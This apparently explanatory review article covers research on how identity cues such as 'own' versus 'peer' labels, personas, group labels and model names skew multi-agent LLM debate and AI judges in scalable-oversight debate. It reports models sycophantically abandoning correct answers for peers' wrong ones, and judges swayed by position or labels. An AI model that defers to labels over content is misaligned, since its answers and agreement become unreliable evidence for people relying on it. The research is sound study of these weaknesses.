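# Identity and persona cues that skew outcomes in multi-agent LLM debate

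## How models debate and what counts as an identity cue

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers use it to get better answers than a single instance gives. The term "debate" also refers to judged debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or model, picks the winner.

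In both procedures, the reader of an argument usually learns something about its source. The prompt may label an answer as the reader's own or a peer's, or attach a first name, a profession, a group or a model name. Such information, as distinct from the argument's content, is an identity cue. Since 2025, a series of experiments has kept the arguments fixed and changed only the cues, and different positions have won. Much of the method comes from social psychology, particularly Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s.

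### Peers who revise their answers

The peer procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each copy of a model first answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. Most of the paper's tests used three copies and two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single ChatGPT-based agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among several agents got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, debate's lead over the vote was smaller, at 85.0% to 81.0%, with error margins of about four points on each figure.

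*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a debate round more formally. Each agent's new answer depends on the question, its peers' answers from the previous round and, optionally, its own answer from that round. After the last round, the system takes a majority vote.

Suppose three copies of a model are asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Agents 1 and 3 answer 12:15, but Agent 2 adds incorrectly and answers 12:05. In the next round, Agent 2's prompt repeats the question, then presents the earlier answers in the standard wording that Choi and colleagues use. It introduces 12:05 with "This was your most recent opinion" and the two answers of 12:15 with "Based on the following other agents' opinions". Agent 2 changes its answer to 12:15, and the vote is unanimous.

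Those two introductory phrases are source labels. The task doesn't require them, because the sum is the same whoever calculated it. The final vote also doesn't show whether Agent 2 redid the addition or simply adopted the other agents' answer. If Agents 1 and 3 had made the mistake instead, adopting their answer would have removed the only correct one in the group.

Debate prompts labeled answers by source from the start. The prompt that Du and colleagues used opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents". They noticed that their agents were "agreeable", which they thought might come from instruction tuning or from training on human feedback. Prompts that encouraged stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers, which suggested that a prompt could adjust how much weight an agent gives its own answer relative to a peer's. Choi and colleagues propose removing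 the labels altogether, which they call response anonymization.

### Advocates before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had a different purpose: to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard to check directly. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

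Their example of counting primes shows why a weak judge might be enough. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. In this idealised version, the judge's decision depends only on the question and the statements, not on who made them.

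A judge reading ordinary prose does get that input. Suppose two debaters have read a lease that the judge has not, and they disagree about whether the tenant may keep a dog. Alice argues that the tenant may, quoting a clause that permits pets under ten kilograms. Bob quotes the next clause, which limits the permission to ground-floor flats, and points out that this flat is on the third floor. The judge picks Bob. To follow the exchange, the judge needed to know which debater was defending which answer, and the prompt included their labels for that purpose.

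Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) name their debaters Alice and Bob in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Alice always defends the first answer, and her argument always precedes Bob's in the transcript. They found that judges often favoured an answer for its position, more so in debate than in the other protocols. They recommend randomising which answer comes first, which stops this preference from systematically helping the true or the false answer. But name and position remain tied together, so a judge that favoured Alice for her name would produce the same data as one that favoured whatever came first. The study was not about names, and these two may well have no effect, but its design could not detect one.

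The two procedures also differ in who can be swayed. A peer in multi-agent debate can abandon a correct answer, but in the game Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches answers has conceded. A label therefore skews that game's outcome mainly by influencing the judge.

### The kinds of cue

Researchers have worked with roughly five kinds of identity cue:

- Own or peer. The prompt marks an earlier answer as the reader's own or as another agent's.
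- Demographic persona. A persona is a character or social description that a prompt assigns to a model, such as a gender or a race. Other experiments assign political views or personality traits in the same way.
- Group membership. The prompt places the reader and its peers in the same group (the in-group) or in different ones (the out-group).
- Expertise or status. A peer appears as a doctor, say, or as a senior colleague.
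- Model name. The prompt attributes an answer to a particular model or model family.

Types of identity cue can overlap. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, use three kinds of group label: arbitrary colours ("You have been assigned to Group Blue"), AI assistants versus human participants, and the reading model's own family versus GPT models. The last kind conveys both a model name and a group membership, so a model that follows a peer from its own family may be favouring its own group or acting on a view of how good that family is.

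### Label effects and enactment effects

A persona can alter a debate in two ways. An agent whose system prompt begins "You are a doctor", as one of the occupational prompts in Choi and colleagues' work does, may use more clinical vocabulary, write more confidently and yield less readily to objections. This change in the agent's own behaviour is an enactment effect. If the other agents can see that the answer is attributed to a doctor, they may also defer to it more than they would to the same words from an unnamed peer. This is a label effect, a change in the listeners' response when only the stated source changes.

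An ordinary debate between personas mixes the effects of enactment and label. If the doctor wins more often, the reason could be better arguments, greater stubbornness or the title. An experimenter can isolate enactment by giving an agent the persona and hiding it from everyone else, or isolate the label by attaching the word "doctor" to an answer written by an agent with no persona.

The choice of baseline can blur this distinction even in a careful design. Soffer and colleagues fix the peers' answers in advance, so enactment cannot change what the peers argue. But they also assign the listener to a group in its system prompt, and their neutral baseline has neither that assignment nor any labels on the peers. A difference from the baseline therefore combines the effect of giving the listener an identity with the effect of labelling its peers. Comparing an in-group majority with an out-group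 majority is cleaner, because only the peers' labels differ.

### Swapping the labels

In the basic test for a label effect, the experimenter collects opening answers once and keeps them fixed. The experimenter picks questions on which two answers conflict and shows both answers to a listener, with one label on each, then shows the same pair again with the labels swapped. Across the whole set, each label should be on the correct answer half the time and come first half the time.

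Balancing the labels helps separate their effect from that of the answers' content. Suppose a listener picks the answer marked "expert" 80% of the time. If that answer is always correct, the figure can't show whether the label had any effect, because a listener that ignored labels and reasoned well could score the same. But suppose the experimenter also tests the reverse arrangement, and the listener picks the correct answer 80% of the time when it is marked "expert" and 60% of the time when the wrong answer is. The label then changes accuracy by 20 percentage points, though content still matters a good deal. Average accuracy across the two arrangements is 70%. If the listener also scores 70% with no labels, overall accuracy alone would not reveal the label's effect.

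Many of the experiments use a narrower version in which the peers are always wrong. Soffer and colleagues give the listener seven unanimous incorrect answers and count how often it drops its own judgment for theirs. Conformity can only do harm in this setup, so the results are easy to interpret as error, but the main design cannot show whether the same label would have helped the listener accept a correction. They also swapped the two colours to check that the listener did not favour blue itself, and the results matched to within 1%. The swap rules out an effect of the colour words, but it does not balance cases where the peers are wrong with cases where they are right.

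Freezing the opening answers isolates the effect of labels only in the first revision. Once agents have revised their answers in response to labels, they pass on different text, so in later rounds the arguments change along with the labels. Choi and colleagues take their main measurements from the first round of debate.

### The human experiments behind the designs

Asch seated one real participant among assistants posing as participants. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task, but on some trials the assistants all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Participants went along with them on about 32% of these trials. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 76% conformed at least once. When a single assistant gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5.5%, according to Soffer and colleagues, who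 use this "ally" effect as a benchmark for models.

Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into groups on trivial or random grounds, and the members still favoured their own group when they handed out rewards. In the review *Social Influence and Group Identity*, Spears (2021) interprets this as evidence that categorising people drives the favouritism more than any actual similarity between them does. The arbitrary labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" derive directly from these experiments.

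*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) combined the two ideas. InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a page on a teaching site, describes the line experiment. Fifty psychology undergraduates each took part alongside three confederates, whom the experimenter introduced either as fellow psychology students or as ancient history students from the same university. The confederates unanimously gave a wrong answer on nine of the eighteen trials. Some participants gave their answers aloud, while others wrote them down privately.

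| Confederates | Answer | Mean conforming responses (of 9) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | Public | 5.23 | 58% |
| Out-group | Public | 0.75 | 8% |
| In-group | Private | 3.00 | 33% |
| Out-group | Private | 2.33 | 26% |

Soffer and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that conformity rose from an identity-neutral baseline of 32% to 58% with an in-group and fell to 8% with an out-group. By InThinking's account, there was no neutral condition. The 32% is the rate across all four rows of the table, 138 conforming responses out of a possible 432. It happens to match Asch's figure for groups without labels, so the comparison has some basis, but it draws on separate experiments. Abrams and colleagues measured a gap of 50 percentage points between the in-group and the out-group. Their design cannot show how much of that gap comes from the in-group raising conformity and how much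 from the out-group lowering it.

When people answered privately instead of aloud, the gap shrank to 7 points and was not statistically significant. It is not obvious which condition is closer to a language model's situation. Other agents may read its answer, as in the public condition. But in a one-reply experiment, nobody responds to the answer afterwards, and the model has no standing in the group to lose.

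### When a label is evidence

Psychologists have long distinguished between going along with a group to win its approval and going along because one takes its answer as information. Spears argues that group identity can also produce the second kind of influence, and that deferring to a group's expertise is rational when that expertise is relevant to the topic. He applies this even to animals. Someone alone in a strange forest who sees a rabbit bolt has good reason to be wary, because rabbits know about predators.

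Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in answer A on a question with two options, and a peer answers B. If the peer is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the agent, the agent's confidence in A should drop to about 21%, and it should switch to B. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, the agent's confidence should drop to about 61%, and it should keep its answer. Since the peer's answer is the same in both cases, the agent should consider a truthful label that distinguishes the two peers, especially when it cannot check the argument for itself.

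Whether an agent is wrong to respond to a cue depends on what the cue could reveal. Among copies of one model, the labels "yours" and "another agent's" give no information about which answer is more reliable, since the same model produced both. An arbitrary colour is also uninformative. An expert title is harder to assess, because although a label-swap experiment makes it uninformative by design, the listening agent cannot detect this, and trusting such titles might be sensible elsewhere. The agent is more clearly at fault when it abandons a correct calculation it could have rechecked.

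Labels can also help show how independent the answers are. Seven matching answers from one model family are probably weaker evidence than seven from equally accurate models in different families, because related models tend to share mistakes. If so, a model that gives extra weight to a consensus within its own family should instead give it less.

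## Labelling answers as one's own or a peer's

In a paper presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2026, Choi and colleagues measured how much the labels "yours" and "another agent's" sway copies of one model. They ran debates among five copies at a time, showed each copy one peer's answer beside its own, and compared the standard prompt with a version that leaves out who wrote what. Most models leaned clearly towards the peer's answer when the answers were labelled, and most of that lean disappeared without the labels. It is hard to attribute the difference to the labels themselves, because the two prompts also differ in other ways.

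### Conformity and obstinacy

The two basic measures, conformity and obstinacy, cover only cases where an agent and its peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two may not add up to 100%, because the agent can also switch to a third answer. Llama-8B did so in about 40% of its disagreements on grade-school word problems when it saw the labels.

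In one transcript from Choi and colleagues, an agent changes its answer in a way they count as conformity. The question describes a seven-month-old on cow's-milk formula who still has watery diarrhoea after a bout of enteritis. A copy of Llama-8B correctly picks transient lactase deficiency. Its peer's reasoning also points towards lactose, but the peer chooses fructose intolerance. With labels, the agent reviews the options and arrives at lactase deficiency again, then mentions the other agent's suggestion and changes its final answer to fructose intolerance. Without labels on the same two texts, the agent keeps the right answer. Choi and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and since the agents sample their answers at random, a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

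An agent that was unsure of its answer and finds the peer's more plausible ought to switch, so high conformity is not a fault in itself. To separate such justified switches from a label effect, Choi and colleagues need an account of what the agent believed before it read the labels, which they take from their earlier work.

### The belief model from *Debate or Vote*

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked whether debate adds anything to a majority vote on the opening answers. They represent an agent's belief by one positive number for each possible answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as its parameters, then draws an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers.

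An agent's belief can be pictured as an urn of balls labelled with answers. If the urn holds three balls marked A and two marked B, a random draw gives A 60% of the time. Thirty and twenty balls would give the same odds, but one extra ball would barely change them, so the total number of balls measures how firmly the agent holds its belief. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it reads, including its own. This update follows Bayes' rule if the answers are independent draws from the distribution the agent is trying to learn. It ignores the arguments behind the answers, so a careful proof and a bare guess each add one ball.

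Suppose A is right and two identical agents each start with three balls for A and two for B. Each reads two answers, of which 1.2 on average are A, so its expected share for A is 4.2 out of 7, which is still 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. A single debate may move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but in this model debate does not improve agents on average.

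Voting does help in the same model. If five agents answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 84% of the time. *Debate or Vote* proves that the vote's success rate approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the single most likely one. The proof's bound on that rate is loose for small groups. With four options and a 20-point lead for the right answer, it applies only above 100 agents, but a separate bound covers any number of agents who are each right more than half the time.

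The martingale result also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition, but agents arranged in a line or a ring may not once their beliefs diverge.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate variant 73.8% and a vote among five agents 76.9%. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. But voting's lead over debate for Qwen depends heavily on simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate variant 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and that variant 73.4%. The average agent's accuracy also did not always stay flat from round to round. On formal logic, Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, a larger decline than one would expect from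 a martingale.

Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate beat the vote could depend on how the final answer was extracted. On grade-school word problems, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0% when they used the extraction method from the original debate experiments by Du and colleagues. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the advantage that early papers reported for debate may therefore have come from misread answers.

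They then changed the update so that right answers would count for more. When agents that reached the right answer always kept it, accuracy rose well above the plain vote's, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance. Two practical versions, which used the majority's answer in place of the right one, raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote's.

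### Weighting answers by their label

In the urn model every answer adds one ball, whoever gave it. Choi and colleagues replace this with two weights, one for the agent's own previous answer and one for its peer's. After a disagreement, the two measures become:

- conformity = (belief in the peer's answer + peer weight) ÷ total
- obstinacy = (belief in own answer + own weight) ÷ total

The total is the sum of all the agent's belief numbers after the update. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between the measures:

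- gap = (belief difference + identity bias) ÷ total

The belief difference is the agent's prior belief in the peer's answer minus its prior belief in its own. The identity bias is the weight the agent gives the peer's answer minus the weight it gives its own. If the two weights are equal, the identity bias is zero and only the belief difference remains. Response anonymization is meant to make the weights equal, since an agent that cannot tell whose answer is whose has no basis for weighting them differently.

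Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent has belief 3 in its own and 2 in its peer's. With labels, it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 4 to the peer's. The total is 10, so conformity is 6/10 and obstinacy is 4/10, a gap of 0.2. Without labels, it adds 2.5 to each answer, so conformity is 4.5/10 and obstinacy is 5.5/10, a gap of −0.1. The labels therefore change a slight preference for the agent's own answer into a preference for the peer's.

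The Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which is 0.3 in this example. Choi and colleagues also give a closed formula for it, the peer weight minus the own weight, divided by the total. Here that is (4 − 1)/10, or 0.3 again. A positive IBC indicates sycophancy towards the peer, and a negative one indicates self-bias.

The formula holds only if the total is the same under both prompts, so the example uses weights that add up to 5 under each. If the anonymous weights were 1 each, the total would be 7, the anonymous gap would be −0.14 and the measured IBC would be 0.34. The coefficient would then include part of the belief difference, even though the agent's beliefs and its weights under the standard prompt had not changed.

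This condition can be checked against the published rates. In the belief model, the chance of a third answer is the belief in all such answers divided by the total, so equal totals imply equal shares of third answers. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, those shares differ by less than three percentage points between the two prompts. The clear exception is Llama-8B on grade-school word problems, where third answers drop from 40% to 28%. The check isn't very demanding, because many combinations have almost no third answers.

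Choi and colleagues tested the belief model by fitting it to some of the debates and comparing its rates with those observed. For Qwen-7B on medical questions, the fitted gap was 0.452 and the observed gap was 0.435. The fit was worse on harder science questions, where the fitted gap was 0.483 and the observed gap was 0.392. Because they estimated the weights from the debates, the agreement shows that the model can describe such data, which is easier than predicting new debates.

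### Results for five models

The models are all open-weight: Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The benchmarks are GPQA (198 expert-written science questions), the professional medicine part of MMLU (272 questions), HellaSwag (300 sentence completions) and GSM8K (300 grade-school word problems). Each cell below gives the gap in the first round of debate with labels, then without them. The IBC is the first number minus the second.

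| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

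Eighteen of the 20 IBC values are positive. Mistral-7B has the two negative values, −0.015 on medicine and −0.145 on GSM8K. The largest value is Qwen-32B's 0.584 on medicine, where conformity fell from 80.0% to 51.2% when the labels were removed. The bigger Qwen model's IBC is higher than the smaller one's on medicine but lower on the other three benchmarks, so the bigger model was not consistently less biased.

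Some of these values rest on few cases, because a model that usually gets a question right seldom disagrees with its own copies. Qwen-32B's four rates on GSM8K all fit fractions of 55, which suggests that they come from only about 55 disagreements. If so, its IBC of about 0.09 reflects three fewer switches to the peer's answer and two more repeats of its own. The rates on medicine fit 125 disagreements, with 100 switches to the peer's answer under the standard prompt and 64 under the anonymous one. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

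### What a gap of zero means

For identical agents, the anonymous gap should average zero however badly they judge, so a gap near zero is not evidence that they have stopped favouring either side and now judge by content.

The earlier example shows why. The agent with beliefs of 3 and 2 happened to give the answer it believed in more, while its identical peer gave the other one. The peer therefore has belief 2 in its own answer and 3 in the one it reads. Its anonymous gap is 0.1, which cancels the first agent's −0.1. With labels, the peer's gap is 0.4, so the two average 0.3, which equals the IBC. Choi and colleagues state as a corollary that the expected gap for identical agents is zero once the weights are equal.

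The result doesn't depend on their belief model. The anonymous prompt, as printed in the paper, contains the question and two answers in random order. It doesn't identify which answer the copy wrote, and the copies have no other memory of the previous round. On average, an agent that always picked the longer answer, or tossed a coin, would therefore repeat its own answer as often as it adopted its peer's.

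Llama-8B's gap of −0.157 on medicine therefore needs explaining. Choi and colleagues attribute non-zero anonymous gaps to the remaining differences in belief. This is right for a particular pair of answers, but those differences should cancel across identical agents. The deviation may be sampling noise, or the agents may have been able to identify their own answers from something outside the printed prompt. Noise looks likely overall, since ten of the anonymous gaps are positive and ten are negative, with a mean of −0.016.

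If these gaps are noise, they show roughly how far a value can stray from a true figure of zero. Their typical size (root mean square) is about 0.08. Eight of the 20 IBC values are no larger than 0.1 in either direction, so they are weak evidence about individual models. The evidence for sycophancy comes mainly from the eleven values that are at least 0.2.

By symmetry, the anonymous gap should have been zero, but it accounts for about half of Llama-8B's IBC of 0.307 on medicine. The labelled gap of 0.151 is therefore probably the better estimate. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, using the labelled gap makes the self-bias stronger, at −0.302 instead of −0.145. Overall, 18 of the 20 labelled gaps are positive, the same count as for the IBC.

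### Right answers lost and gained

Conformity counts both helpful and harmful switches to a peer's answer, so it is more useful to measure them separately. For Qwen-32B on medicine, anonymization reduced the abandonment of right answers by 64.3% but the correction of wrong ones by only 14.9%.

In Choi and colleagues' belief model, the chances of adopting a right answer and a wrong one include the same peer weight, so reducing that weight should lower both by the same number of percentage points. But overall conformity fell by 29 points, while corrections fell by 14.9% in relative terms, which is at most 15 points. If both figures describe the same disagreements, switches to wrong answers must have fallen considerably more than switches to right ones, which the model does not predict. The standard prompt seems to have made the agents worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well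 as more likely to adopt the peer's answer.

Choi and colleagues nevertheless found final accuracy "largely unchanged" for both Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks. The large drop in abandonment may have involved too few answers to change accuracy much. The published percentages would fit a fall from 42 to 15 in abandoned right answers and from 47 to 40 in corrections. The net gain from debate would then rise from 5 right answers to 25. Five agents answering 272 questions give 1,360 answers, so the extra 20 would raise the average agent's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The accuracy of the majority vote could change even less, because one agent's change of mind often leaves the majority answer the same.

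They also offer a theoretical reason. Their proof that the average agent's belief is a martingale holds for any pair of weights, as long as all the agents draw from the same distribution, so anonymization shouldn't raise expected accuracy. The proof also covers the biased debate. If it describes real agents, sycophancy doesn't lower their expected accuracy either, and removing labels needs a justification other than expected accuracy.

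Choi and colleagues base the case for removing the labels on reliability, saying that agents that respond to content are more trustworthy than agents that respond to labels. This matters most to someone who treats agreement among the agents as evidence. If an agent adopts its peer's answer because of a label, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. For someone who only needs the final answer, the accuracy results give little reason to prefer either prompt, although removing the labels has no drawback.

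### Personas, more peers and a second round

In one extension, which the paper describes as a test of "heterogeneous" agents, each debate still used copies of a single model, but the system prompts made them an assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On medicine, the IBC fell from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B, from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B and from 0.200 to 0.122 for GPT-OSS-20B. The printed prompt still identified the peer only as another agent, so the personas could affect the result mainly through what the agents wrote and how readily they yielded. Choi and colleagues also checked whether agents favoured the doctor and found no such preference. The anonymous gaps rose for all three models, to between 0.055 and 0.083. When agents have different personas, the anonymous gap no longer has to average zero, so subtracting it is more useful here than it was for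 identical copies.

Another extension gave Qwen-7B four peers who all disagreed with it, and counted adopting any of their answers as conformity. The IBC was lower than with one peer on every benchmark. The belief model predicts this fall even when the weights stay the same, so the lower IBC need not mean that labels matter less in a larger group. If the agent in the worked example has four peers who all give the other answer, the gap is 0.64 with labels. The gap is 0.42 when the same total weight is spread equally over the five answers, so the IBC is 0.22 instead of 0.3. The labels change the outcome less because four answers against one would persuade the agent even without them. The agent's total lean towards its peers is much larger than with one peer, so a low IBC in a large group can occur alongside a lot of conformity.

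The coefficient rose in the second round of debate. Choi and colleagues interpret this as compounding bias, since agents now respond to answers that the labels have already shaped. But the rise could also reflect a change in which disagreements remained. If each debate continued from its own first round, the labels had already settled many disagreements in the labelled version that persisted in the anonymous one. The agents who still disagreed may have been stubborn or facing harder questions, so the belief differences that should cancel in the IBC might not. To isolate compounding, an experimenter would have to start both second-round prompts from the same first-round answers.

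### What else changes with the prompt

All of these results compare two complete prompts. The standard prompt presents the agent's own answer first, then the peer's as the opinion of "other agents", and ends with an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" in giving an updated response. The anonymous prompt lists both answers in random order under a single heading, as opinions from agents, and ends with the same instruction.

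The anonymous version changes at least three things. It hides which answer is whose, randomises the order, where previously the peer's answer always came last, and changes what the instruction covers, because "these agents' opinions" originally meant the peer's answer and now means both. A model might base its new answer on the peer's opinion simply because the standard prompt told it to, regardless of identity. A model that favoured whichever answer it read last would also produce a positive IBC. The coefficient measures the combined effect, so the comparison does not fully support the name "identity bias".

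Other experiments have changed only the attribution, and they have mostly found the opposite. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave an agent identical text labelled as its "own" or a "peer's", while controlling for the text's position. They measured the agent's relative preference between two competing answers in logits (the logarithm of the odds), using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Labelling the text as the agent's own increased its influence in all three models, by 0.749, 1.086 and 1.302 logits. These shifts multiply the odds in favour of an answer by between 2.1 and 3.7, which would move an evenly divided agent to between 68% and 79%.

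Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It favoured the peer's answers on all four of Choi and colleagues' benchmarks, but its own text in Batra and colleagues' study. The difference in prompts is one plausible reason. Another is that Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference at the point of answering, without letting it write new reasoning first, while Choi and colleagues recorded its answer after reasoning. Labels could affect an immediate preference differently from an answer the model has reconsidered in writing.

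*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) also found self-bias. A model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it, but this tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different language model "of similar size in billions of parameters".

The effect was much smaller when models had to rate an answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) attributed the same text to the model itself, to another assistant or to no one, and kept the rest of the prompt byte-for-byte identical. Across 40 model versions, the average reliability rating was 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with unattributed text, "own" raised the rating by about 0.06 and "other" lowered it by about 0.05, though the second difference could be zero. They also tested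 whether models would correct a wrong answer. In the comparison at their higher temperature setting, all 34 versions did so every time under either label, so the test could not reveal a difference between labels. One might appear on questions where models sometimes fail.

A wrong message also seems to mislead a model about as often with a peer label as without one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that the receiving model could answer correctly alone. The model saw a wrong draft attributed to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to no one. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer in 17, 16 and 18 of 64 cases respectively, compared with 1 of 64 when the prompt contained no draft. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched less often, in 10, 8 and 10 of 64 cases. The experiment had no "own" label, so it tests deference to a peer and not the choice between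 oneself and a peer.

The results most likely conflict because the order and wording of Choi and colleagues' standard prompt push agents towards the peer's answer, strongly enough to outweigh a modest preference for text marked as their own. A fuller design could test this by crossing the two labels with the two positions, keeping one neutral instruction throughout, and starting every version from the same opening answers. If agents favoured the answer labelled as the peer's in either position, it would be fair to call the tendency sycophancy. If they favoured whichever answer came last in the prompt, shuffling the answers would remove the lean towards the peer, and the labels could remain.

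## Gender and race personas

A speaker's gender or race has no bearing on the answer to a physics question, so an agent that weighed only the arguments would ignore it. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested whether three language models ignore these traits by giving them the same opening answers under different personas. The rate at which listeners gave up their position varied with the persona by 1 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

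In the abstract of the AAAI proceedings version (March 2026), Li and colleagues say that models perceive men and White people as less trustworthy, that agents with these personas insist less on their own views, and that agents favour others who share their persona. White personas got the lowest trust score in every setting, but the other claims hold only for some models and tasks.

### Separating the label from the persona

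In the problem-solving task, two agents discuss a multiple-choice science question from GPQA, one starting with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 write several responses to each question, and kept the 455 that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In the persuasion task, one agent (the persuadee) supports or opposes a claim, and another argues the opposite. The 854 claims concern political, ethical and social issues, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. GPT-4o first filtered out any that explicitly involved gender or race.

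The gender personas are woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary, and the race personas are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. The system prompt assigns one persona and adds, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The other agent's prompt also names the persona, referring to "the woman's answer", for example, instead of an unnamed peer's.

For their main measures, Li and colleagues pair an agent that has a persona with one that has none, for a single round:

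- The trustworthiness of a persona is the share of cases in which the agent without a persona switches to the position of the agent with it.
- The insistence of a persona is the share of cases in which the agent with it does not switch to the position of the agent without one.

Differences in trustworthiness are label effects, because the listener has no persona and reads the same prepared texts under every label. For insistence, the agent making the decision has the persona, so any differences are enactment effects. The trustworthiness score counts only changes of position, which is narrower than its name suggests.

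Averaged over the models, tasks and persona sets, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring personas differed by 6.7 points in trustworthiness and 4.7 in insistence. Much of the trustworthiness gap comes from race personas in the persuasion task, where the gaps were 12.3 points on GPT-4o, 12.9 on Gemini and 9.6 on DeepSeek. The other nine trustworthiness gaps average 5.0.

Some gap between the highest and lowest scores would appear even if a model ignored the persona labels. The published trustworthiness rates for problem solving match fractions with a denominator of 455, which suggests one run per question from each starting answer, or 910 runs per persona. If the runs were independent, the highest and lowest of five personas that a model treated identically would typically differ by about three or four points. The expected gap is probably smaller because every persona faced the same questions.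 Even so, the gender gaps in problem solving, 1.3 points on GPT-4o and 2.6 on DeepSeek, are little evidence of bias. In persuasion, Li and colleagues found that the difference between the most disparate personas was statistically significant at the 1% level on all three models.

### Whose arguments persuade

Each cell below gives the share of persuasion cases in which a listener without a persona changed its stance. The "no label" column covers runs where neither agent had a persona.

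| Persuader's label | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| Man | 71.6% | 40.8% | 76.7% |
| Woman | 77.0% | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

On GPT-4o, the White persona's persuasion rate was 66.4%, at least 9.9 points below that of every other race. This was only 1.5 points below the rate for a persuader with no label, while the other three races were 8 to 11 points above the unlabelled rate. On all three models, men persuaded slightly more often than unlabelled agents. For the most part, then, the models gave extra weight to the other labels and treated "White" and "man" much like no label. Li and colleagues describe the White persona's lower rate as distrust of advantaged groups, and compare it to the public's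 growing distrust of elites. Another possible cause is anti-discrimination training that overshot. These numbers aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The absolute persuasion rates in the single-round tests are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. Gemini and DeepSeek rarely changed their stance in the first round, so Li and colleagues told persuadees in these tests to state a stance without justifying it. This made them much easier to persuade. It may also have made them easier to sway with a label, since having to write out reasons might expose a weak argument. The longer debates, in which persuadees do explain their stances, are a check on this.

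### Right and wrong answers in problem solving

Persuasion tasks have no correct answer, so a change of stance there is neither a mistake nor a correction. For problem solving, the published scores are split by whether the starting answer was right, but the caption seems to reverse the rows for trustworthiness. According to the caption, "True" means that the agent with the persona started with the right answer. In the runs without personas, however, trustworthiness and insistence describe the same exchanges, and the figures are consistent only if "True" refers to the listener in both tables. If the caption were correct, models would follow wrong answers more often than right ones, which is hard to reconcile with groups mostly agreeing on the right answer in the end.

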